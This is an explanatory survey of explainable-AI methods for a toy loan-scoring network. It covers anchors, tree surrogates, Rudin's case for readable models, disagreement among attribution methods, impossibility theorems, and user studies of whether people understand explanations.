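When there are many features, KernelSHAP has to sample combinations of them, which adds random error. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) presents an unbiased version of the estimate whose properties are easier to analyse, and *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) revises how the method weights the combinations.

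### Anchors

It is often unclear how far from the applicant a linear surrogate still applies. Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors, rules that specify when they apply, with this problem in mind. Their *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposed judging an explanation by how often people think they can predict the model from it (coverage), how often those predictions are right (precision), and how much effort it takes.

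For an anchor, the software can calculate the rule's coverage and precision. Günther and colleagues define coverage as the probability that a random case satisfies the rule, and precision as the share of those cases that get the same decision as the person concerned. The software looks for the rule with the highest coverage whose precision is above some minimum, such as 95 per cent.

Suppose the example bank's applicants are spread evenly over incomes and debts from zero to €60,000. Our applicant satisfies all of these rules for a refusal:

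| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to €30,000 and debt of at least €20,000 | 33% | 100% |
| Income below €40,000 and debt of at least €20,000 | 44% | 100% |
| Income below €40,000 | 67% | 92% |

If the minimum precision is 95 per cent, the second rule is the best of the three, and it holds for the network without exception. If the minimum is 90 per cent, the third rule is the best, and the explanation no longer mentions debt, even though the applicant would get the loan without the debt. Precision also depends on who applies. If applicants' debts ranged only up to €30,000, the third rule's precision would fall to 83 per cent.

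An anchor describes changes that would not help an applicant, so unlike a counterfactual, it does not identify one that would. An applicant can infer from the second rule that they must either earn at least €40,000 or owe less than €20,000, but that may not be enough. For example, paying off €1,000 takes our applicant outside the rule but raises the score only to 1.1.

### Trees extracted from a whole network

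A global surrogate imitates the network's decisions for everyone. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early method called TREPAN. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the income at least €50,000?", and treats the network's decisions as correct when building it.

An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as it adds questions, because fewer training examples reach each new branch. TREPAN gets more data by generating new inputs that fit the branch and having the network classify them. Craven and Shavlik report that their trees were comprehensible and had high fidelity.

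A tree for the example bank might approve everyone who earns at least €50,000, refuse everyone who earns less than €30,000, and approve the rest if they owe less than €20,000. It matches the network's decision for 93 per cent of the evenly spread applicants, but a tree that refused everybody would match it for 68 per cent, because the network refuses that many. If a lender's network refused 95 per cent of applicants, a surrogate could reach 95 per cent fidelity by refusing everyone, without capturing anything about how the network chooses whom to approve.

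The tree also misleads our applicant badly, because its rules imply that paying off €1,000 would be enough. Adding more questions would bring the tree closer to the network's sloping boundary, but a tree with hundreds of questions is hardly easier to read than a network.

Later work often calls this approach distillation and trains the surrogate on the network's probabilities as well as its decisions. The probabilities contain extra information, for instance that a handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used this method to train a tree on handwritten digits. It raised the tree's accuracy from about 94 per cent to about 97, compared with more than 99 for the network. But each question in the tree used a weighted sum of all the pixels, so the tree was much harder to read than one about income and debt. Researchers have also trained a second network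 to convert the first one's weights into a tree, for cases where privacy prevents access to the training data.

A lender could also discard the network and use the extracted tree to make its decisions. The tree would then be a completely faithful explanation of those decisions, because it would be the model that made them.

### The same decisions for different reasons

Suppose every past applicant earned at most €40,000 and owed exactly two thirds of their income, as our applicant does. The network's score for all of them is income minus debt. A surrogate that divides income by three gives the same scores without using debt. Another surrogate that divides debt by two also matches every score, but it implies that borrowing more would raise the score. Both surrogates have an R² of 1, but neither describes how the network computes the score.

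To tell them apart, the lender has to try an application that breaks the pattern, such as (3, 0). The network gives it a 3, which shows that debt counts against the applicant. But nobody like that has ever applied, so a real network's output for this application could be arbitrary. The copies that can separate two correlated reasons may therefore be too unrealistic to show how the network treats real people.

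Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a real example. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculates from the other two. (ProPublica also found that the system's errors differed by race, and this objection doesn't affect that finding.)

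Outsiders had no access to COMPAS, so they couldn't settle the matter by changing a defendant's race and rerunning it. A bank can run this kind of test on its own network.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand. A surrogate that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If it matches the original only 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the affected person usually can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

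Readable models also make it easier for operators to add information that the model lacks. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to account for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see what was missing. Mistakes in the data would be easier to spot too. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and if people make typing errors in 1 per cent of them, most defendants will have at least one error in their file.

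Rudin calls the commonly assumed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. She argues that many different models can usually fit limited data about equally well. If this set of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple, readable one.

An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to find a short list of rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

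Rudin admits that finding readable models can take a lot of computing and expert work. Rudin thinks commercial incentives are a bigger obstacle, because a company can hardly charge for each use of a model that consists of three published rules. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, dispute parts of this argument but don't directly reject its conclusion. They say that Rudin's criticism applies best to methods that use only inputs and outputs, and that methods with access to the network's internals can be faithful. Their evidence includes Grad-CAM passing the randomisation test, but this is weak support because pure noise also does well on that test. They argue more convincingly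 that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault, as LIME did with the word "Posting".

Their strongest objection concerns patterns that nobody knows how to write down. Researchers spent decades designing features for image recognition and language processing, and networks that learned their own features then did far better. Crook and colleagues infer from this that some patterns are too complex for simple models. The Rashomon argument doesn't rule this out, since its conclusion is only that a simple model probably exists if the set of good models is large enough.

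### The cost in accuracy

For data in tables, the evidence mostly favours Rudin. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data, and that one won a prize. It was an additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores.

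The more recent lending benchmarks in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* are less favourable to readable models, since tree ensembles still outperform logistic regression. Logistic regression is among the simplest readable models, so an additive model might close part of the gap. Any remaining gap also affects applicants, because a less accurate model rejects more people who would have repaid.

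For pictures, whether a readable model can be as accurate as an ordinary neural network depends on what counts as readable. Rudin's example, the prototype network ProtoPNet, was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But people can't read how it measures similarity, which is why it could match a bird's head to a stomach. For free text, no model that a person could read through performs nearly as well as a modern language model.

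A lender can sometimes avoid the choice by dividing the work between two models. A language model could extract the monthly rent from an applicant's bank statements, and an additive model could then make the decision from the rent, income and debt. The applicant could check the rent figure and see how much it affected the decision, even though nobody could explain how the language model found it.

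Rudin also proposes a milder rule requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A lender with tabular data could do this fairly easily, and would learn how much accuracy it gains by using a model that needs a surrogate to explain it.

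## Is there a limit that no explanation of a single decision can pass?

A data scientist who distrusts one explanation of a decision can compare it with the result of a second method. The two often disagree. Even when they agree, the data scientist may not know how the model would treat a slightly different application, because theorists have shown that an exact explanation can leave this open.

### When the methods disagree

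Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP values are on different scales.

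The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both. For the refused applicant at (3, 2) and a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 2 for income and −1 for debt, while occlusion gives 1 and −2. Feature agreement is 0 for k = 1, because the top features differ. For k = 2, both measures are 1. A loan officer who reads only the top feature would see a contradiction, even though the two explanations include the same features with the same signs.

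Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, and more still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they scored large segments of a picture (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

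In an online study, participants chose between conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had faced conflicting explanations at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two used a measure such as fidelity.

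### Eight methods, one calculation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain much of the disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the network f around the applicant x₀:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ

The methods differ in how they change the application, and in whether the loss ℓ compares the two models' outputs or their slopes.

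| Method | How it changes the application | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds larger noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds larger noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Shrinks all figures together, very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinks all figures together, by anything up to 100% | Slopes |
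| LIME and KernelSHAP | Remove random sets of features, with different weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | Outputs |

This fits a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in tabular data. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods that add noise disagreed strongly with methods that shrink the input values. Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit into either group.

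Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the best linear model would make over all inputs. The formula "income minus debt", for instance, is exact around our applicant but gives 3 for someone at (5, 2), whom the example network scores at 5. The result is modest, since a linear formula can't match a nonlinear function everywhere, and it doesn't show that explanations fail near the applicant.

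One suggested test for choosing between methods is whether the explanation recovers the model when the model is itself linear. For continuous data such as income, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other methods return each weight multiplied by the applicant's figure, which measures contribution instead of sensitivity, so the test favours people who want to know about sensitivity.

Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the explanation methods agree, with a setting for how much disagreement to allow. The data scientist would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and still miss the same thing.

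Using one method consistently doesn't produce a stable ranking either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If one network relies on monthly income and an equally good one relies on annual income, a single ranking can be true of both only if it leaves those two features unranked.

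### Two networks with the same explanation

Suppose a second bank uses the example network with one extra unit, which subtracts 10·ReLU(x1 − 3.5) from the score. The unit is off for anyone who earns up to €35,000, so our applicant still scores 1 and the gradient is still (1, −1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients, relevance propagation, occlusion and Shapley values also give the same results for both networks, because none of these methods evaluates the network at an income above €30,000.

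| Application | First bank's score | Second bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), the applicant | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1), with €10,000 less debt | 2 | 2 |
| (3.5, 2), with €5,000 more income | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (4, 2), with €10,000 more income | 2 | −3 |
| (5, 2), with €20,000 more income | 5 | −10 |

The applicant gets the loan from the first bank by earning €10,000 more, but no raise alone is enough at the second, because the score there peaks at 1.5 and then falls sharply. Both banks would have given the applicant identical, correct attributions.

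A different baseline can reveal the difference. Compared with someone at (5, 1), our applicant's Shapley value for income is −4 at the first bank and 11 at the second. But two more units could bring the second bank's scores back to the first bank's from €45,000 upwards, and then this baseline would not reveal the dip either.

### What it means for an explanation to be informative

Günther and colleagues turn this problem into a definition. They start with the class F of functions that the recipient thinks the model could be, such as all decision trees. When the recipient learns their score, only the functions that give this score remain possible. The explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation.

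Now draw a random sample S of other people and consider every list of scores that the model might give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it rules out at least one list:

Pr(F_explain on S is smaller than F_predict on S) > 0

F_predict is the set of functions that remain possible after the applicant learns the score, and F_explain is the set that remain possible after the explanation. The explanation is uninformative if, for any number of people we draw, every list of scores that was possible under F_predict is still possible under F_explain.

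This is a different standard from faithfulness. "Your score was 1 because the network gave you 1" is faithful, but it rules nothing out. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough either. If a decision tree has a gradient of zero at the applicant's figures, we learn that none of its steps falls exactly on those figures, but we learn nothing about its decisions for anyone else.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple. They prove a version of this for tables of data:

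| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes; any polynomial | A function with limits on its slopes and on how fast they change; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, filling gaps regardless of the known inputs | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees with one feature each | A tree of limited depth |
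| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the closest | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | A tree of limited depth; a function with a known limit on its slopes, if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | – | A tree, even of unlimited depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

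The proof for gradients uses the same trick as the second bank's extra unit. Whichever other people we sample, there is a gap between the applicant and the nearest of them. A sufficiently flexible function can have any slope at the applicant's figures and then change slope within the gap. Limiting how fast the slope changes prevents this, but limiting only how steep it is doesn't, because a moderate slope can still reverse almost at once.

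SHAP also uses the model's scores far from the applicant, so its failure is more surprising. Its values depend on the average score and on the scores of hypothetical people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If all features are continuous, a randomly drawn person practically never shares one, so the model could treat real people in any way without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, for which SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution.

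That proof assumes the data have a density, which rules out features that take only a few values. Many applicants have exactly two credit cards or one child, so in real loan data SHAP may carry some information that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Which counterfactuals are informative?

In their abstract, Günther and colleagues call counterfactuals uninformative for differentiable functions. This applies only to counterfactuals that aren't guaranteed to be the closest. The statement "With €10,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" is true at both example banks, but it describes a single point. Without knowing more about the model, it doesn't follow that somebody with €10,500 less debt would get the loan.

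The closest counterfactual implies that every nearer application is refused. By straight-line distance, the closest approved application to (3, 2) is (3.5, 1.5) at both banks, about 0.71 away. Any bank that gives this explanation must therefore refuse everyone within that distance, including someone at (3.4, 1.7). If the second bank's extra unit switched on at €30,100 instead of €35,000, its closest approved application would move to (3.01, 1.01). The closest counterfactual would reveal this change, but the gradient would not.

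Software that changes one feature at a time and reports the smallest successful change doesn't give the same guarantee. It searches only among people who match the applicant exactly on every other feature, and with continuous data a random person almost never does. Günther and colleagues show that these counterfactuals are uninformative for complex models too. In practice, search software also rarely guarantees that it has found the closest point.

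Ordinary counterfactuals are also more useful in one respect than the definition implies, because the single point they describe may be the one the applicant cares about. Someone who pays off exactly €10,000 will get the loan if everything else, including the model, stays the same. The counterfactual doesn't guarantee the loan if they pay off a different amount or their income changes in the meantime.

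### Information that lenders could add

A lender can make an explanation informative by also stating how far it applies. Günther and colleagues prove this for gradients that come with a radius and a limit on how much the gradient changes within it. They also prove it for functions made of linear pieces if the recipient knows where each piece begins and ends.

The first example bank could tell the applicant, "Your score is your income minus your debt, as long as you earn no more than €40,000 and at least as much as you owe." The second bank would have to say €35,000 instead, so the applicant would see that the formula doesn't cover a raise of €10,000. For a large network, the linear regions may be too small for such a statement to help, and the lender would need to find a looser limit that holds over a useful range.

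The negative results still hold if a regulator collects any finite number of explanations of the same kind, though for anchors this is true only if the rules don't overlap. Each explanation constrains the model only in a region that, depending on the model, could be arbitrarily small.

### Would more income help?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), addresses the narrower question of whether we can tell from an attribution how the output would respond if one feature changed. The main theorem covers methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Linearity, as the paper uses the term, means that if a model adds up a separate score for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's score.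 Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The problem arises because two scores can have the same attribution to income but change in opposite directions when income rises. For example, one score based on income alone is x1, the income in tens of thousands of euros, and another is 2·x1 up to €20,000 and 6 − x1 above that. Both give 0 to someone without income and 3 to someone who earns €30,000, so any method that satisfies completeness must attribute 3 to income in both cases. But another €1,000 would raise the first score by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1.

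The theorem generalises this to any two patterns of behaviour near the applicant, such as rising and falling. Suppose somebody uses the attribution to guess which pattern a model follows. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the guaranteed probabilities of guessing right for models of the first and second kind. Tossing a coin guarantees 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin. The result requires continuous features, a baseline at least partly outside the range in question, and a class of models flexible enough to include the necessary bends. Large enough ReLU networks are.

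An attribution near zero is no more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow without further assumptions about the model.

The plain gradient can be used to answer the question if the change is small enough. At the second bank, it correctly shows that more income helps, and this holds for the next €5,000. But the applicant can't tell from the gradient how small the change has to be.

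### Good advice can change abruptly

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that it is sometimes impossible to give two nearly identical applicants nearly identical advice that works, even though doing so seems fair. For the advice to work, the attribution only has to point towards some change that the person can make and that would improve the decision enough. The attribution is robust if it never changes abruptly when the input changes slightly.

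Suppose a bank scores the requested term t of a loan (in years) as (t − 3)² and approves scores of at least 1. It therefore accepts terms of up to two years or at least four. Applicants can change the term by no more than a year. Someone who asks for three years and one month can get approved only by lengthening the loan, and someone who asks for two years and eleven months only by shortening it. Robust advice would have to change gradually from "longer" to "shorter" between these two requests, so at some point it would recommend no change, even though every applicant in between could get the loan by changing the term.

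SmoothGrad is provably robust, so by the theorem it must fail for some models. It fails for this one because the average slope is zero for a three-year loan. Counterfactuals work for everyone here, but the recommended change jumps at three years. The theorem covers them too, since a recommended change is also a list with one number per feature.

The theorem shows that such models exist, including quite simple ones, but it doesn't apply to every model. For a linear model, the same direction works for everyone. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning several options instead of one. The applicant who wants three years could then hear about both the shorter and the longer loan, which seems better than hearing about only one.

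### What the theorems do not show

These results don't describe the networks that training usually produces. A trained network may be smooth around most applicants, so its gradient could be a good guide over a useful range. The theorems show that the recipient can't know this from the explanation, though the lender can investigate it because it has the network.

Günther and colleagues also set a strict standard for what counts as informative. In the earlier example, the rule "income below €40,000" correctly predicted a refusal for 92 per cent of the applicants it covered. That rule doesn't meet their standard if the model could be any tree, because any particular applicant might be among the exceptions, although most people would find it informative. They leave conclusions that are only probable to future research.

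The positive results can mean almost nothing in practice. A decision tree with 50 levels can have about a quadrillion end points. SHAP counts as informative for such trees because their depth is limited, but the proof relies on a sample of about a quadrillion people. The definition requires an explanation to carry some information but doesn't specify how much.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training makes attributions more useful than their theorem guarantees. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to changes of that size. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets,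 but no method clearly beat chance on images.

The test of direction probably scored SHAP and integrated gradients too low, because it treated a positive attribution as a sign that more of the feature would help. Our applicant's income gets −4 against the baseline of (5, 1) because more income would help and the applicant has less of it than the baseline. A reader who knew the baseline would not take the −4 to mean that more income would hurt. This may be one reason why integrated gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since nobody is below the minimum. It doesn't explain the poor results on sensitivity, where the sign played no role.

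For a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. To find out whether ten features matter, the software changes them at random and checks whether the output changes. In their example, about 20,000 tries detect a relevant effect more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing one feature is easy. The second bank could enter our applicant's file with incomes from €30,000 to €60,000 and see that no raise in that range would be enough.

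### The lender chooses the explanation

All these limits apply even if the lender is doing its best to help, and it may have reasons not to. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. But a bank that expects a refused applicant to use the explanation against it would rather give one that is hard to challenge.

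The bank usually also picks the method, its settings and the baseline. It can change the baseline, as in the earlier example, and truthfully name either debt or income as the only reason for refusing our applicant. Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom lets the explainer choose whichever explanation suits it without anyone noticing, and that local post-hoc explanations are therefore "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings. Developers can also deliberately build models that produce misleading explanations.

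Their division is slightly too simple for lending, because a bank also wants customers who will repay and so has some reason to give good advice about recourse. The conflict is strongest when an applicant contests a decision.

An outside auditor could in principle check the bank's explanations, but Günther and colleagues cite Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg (2024), who found local explanations hard to audit. The definition used by Günther and colleagues suggests one reason, since an uninformative explanation is compatible with any scores that other people might have received. An auditor who knows nothing about the model's complexity could therefore collect every other customer's score and still be unable to show that the applicant's gradient was wrong.

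A rule without exceptions is easier to check. If the bank says it refuses everyone who earns less than €40,000 and owes at least €20,000, a single approved customer who earns €38,000 and owes €25,000 disproves the rule. A consumer group could find such a customer by comparing letters, without access to the network.

An auditor with access to the network hardly needs explanations. Entering (4, 2) at both example banks reveals the difference that the attributions did not show. Bordt and colleagues also conclude that outsiders can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and usually do better to test the decisions directly. They add that anyone unwilling to leave the bank this much discretion would have to forbid the black box and require an interpretable model. Otherwise, whether a black box is acceptable depends on how well outsiders can examine it, and Bordt and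 colleagues leave the question of how to do this to future research.

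## Do people understand and use these explanations?

A loan officer can misread a faithful explanation, and a refused applicant may not know what to do with one. Researchers study this by giving people explanations and then asking whether they understand the system (felt understanding) or setting a task that requires understanding it, such as predicting the model's next decision (tested understanding). The two measures often give different results.

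### Predicting the model's decisions

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people 40 jagged curves each and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The AI chose A if one short stretch of the curve had a peak and B if it had a valley. The rest of the curve had random bumps of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch, but the heatmap didn't show what to look for there. Participants saw the AI's answer after each of the first 20 curves but not after the last 20, which counted as the test.

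The researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, so they could make the heatmap wrong by a known amount. They did this by shifting the highlighted area sideways.

| Overlap between heatmap and correct stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

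Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, so people shown the two worst heatmaps learned almost nothing from them. The difference between the two best could be due to chance. Faithfulness therefore mattered, but small improvements in it may make no difference to readers.

Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. Of the 51 who had one, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others stayed near 50 per cent. Only 12 of those 23 could say what pattern the AI used. The task was deliberately abstract, and people working with familiar concepts, such as a loan officer considering debt, might do better.

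Every group in that study had a heatmap, so the results can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Hase and Bansal made that comparison with 32 students in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks before and after they saw explanations. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether people earned more than $50,000. Half the cases were ones the network got wrong, so the students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

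Hase and Bansal tested LIME, anchors, prototypes, counterfactuals and a combination of all four. Only LIME on the income data clearly helped, raising accuracy from about 71 per cent by 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 20). With ten combinations of method and data, at least one result this strong would occur by chance roughly 13 per cent of the time even if no method worked. But the study was small and could easily have missed real benefits. For the combined method on film reviews, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

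Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test with 1,150 people and six attribution methods. Participants studied an image classifier's decisions with or without heatmaps, then predicted its decisions on new pictures with no heatmaps. The table gives their accuracy in the last of three sessions.

| Pictures | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps, depending on the method |
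|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Leaves of different plants | 78.6% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| ImageNet photographs, half of them misclassified | 58.8% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap that highlights the snow reveals this, and Grad-CAM helped people most. On the ImageNet photographs, no method helped people do better over the three sessions as a whole than they did without a heatmap. One plausible reason is that a heatmap shows which part of the picture mattered but not what the network detected there, so people learn the rule when the location is enough to guess it. Colin and colleagues also found that the usual measures of faithfulness didn't predict which methods would help people.

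### Feeling that you understand

In the study with the curves, 59 per cent of people with a perfect heatmap agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst heatmaps, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although their accuracy was close to chance. People's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct, and even then the correlations were at most 0.43.

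Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A bank that asks customers whether its refusal letters are clear would therefore learn little about whether customers understand the letters.

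Researchers still often measure only how people feel about explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people feel that they understood an AI's decisions better, and those whose sense of understanding rose most also gained the most trust. The result would look the same if the language model had written fluent text about a misleading heatmap.

Trust is only weakly related to explainability. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which means explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge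 how well a system performed.

### Catching the model's mistakes

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, provides the largest body of evidence on people working with AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. Effects are measured with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

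The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. The larger gain also doesn't show that people understood the explanations. Suppose a loan officer makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time and the model 85 per cent. If explanations persuade the officer to follow the model every time, the officer's accuracy rises by 15 points, even though the officer catches none of the model's mistakes.

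A 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found that explanations did not help a person and an AI working together outperform the better of the two working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined its 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers.

In studies with explanations but no such feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.3), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a reliable answer. No study had varied the feedback at random, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, lending is a hard case, because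 a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have.

Experiments on individual explanation methods show that people readily accept wrong answers. In *HIVE* (2021), a series of 19 studies with 50 people each, some participants saw a network's prediction for a bird photograph, together with an explanation, and said whether they believed the prediction. The explanations came from four methods: Grad-CAM; the prototype network ProtoPNet; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the picture; and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

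| Method | Belief in correct predictions | Belief in wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

In *HIVE*, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Grad-CAM barely helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and ProtoPNet helped more. The study had no group without explanations, so its figures don't show that the explanations caused people to believe the predictions. *HIVE* also simplified the prototype methods for its participants. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this hid the similarity scores on which such networks base their decisions.

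In a harder task from the same series, people had to pick the correct prediction out of four, each shown with its own explanation. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, they succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right. When the network was wrong, which is when an operator most needs help, they succeeded 26.4 per cent of the time, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

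Readable models don't solve this problem by themselves. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting the model's output. But those who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them. This weakens Rudin's argument that readable models make mistakes easier to spot, though a bank's trained staff may cope better with a formula than online participants did.

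Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested people on law-school admission questions and on judging the tone of reviews, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not make them more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and its confidence, but it made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

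### Clinicians and biased models

Online participants have little at stake and usually know little about the task. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

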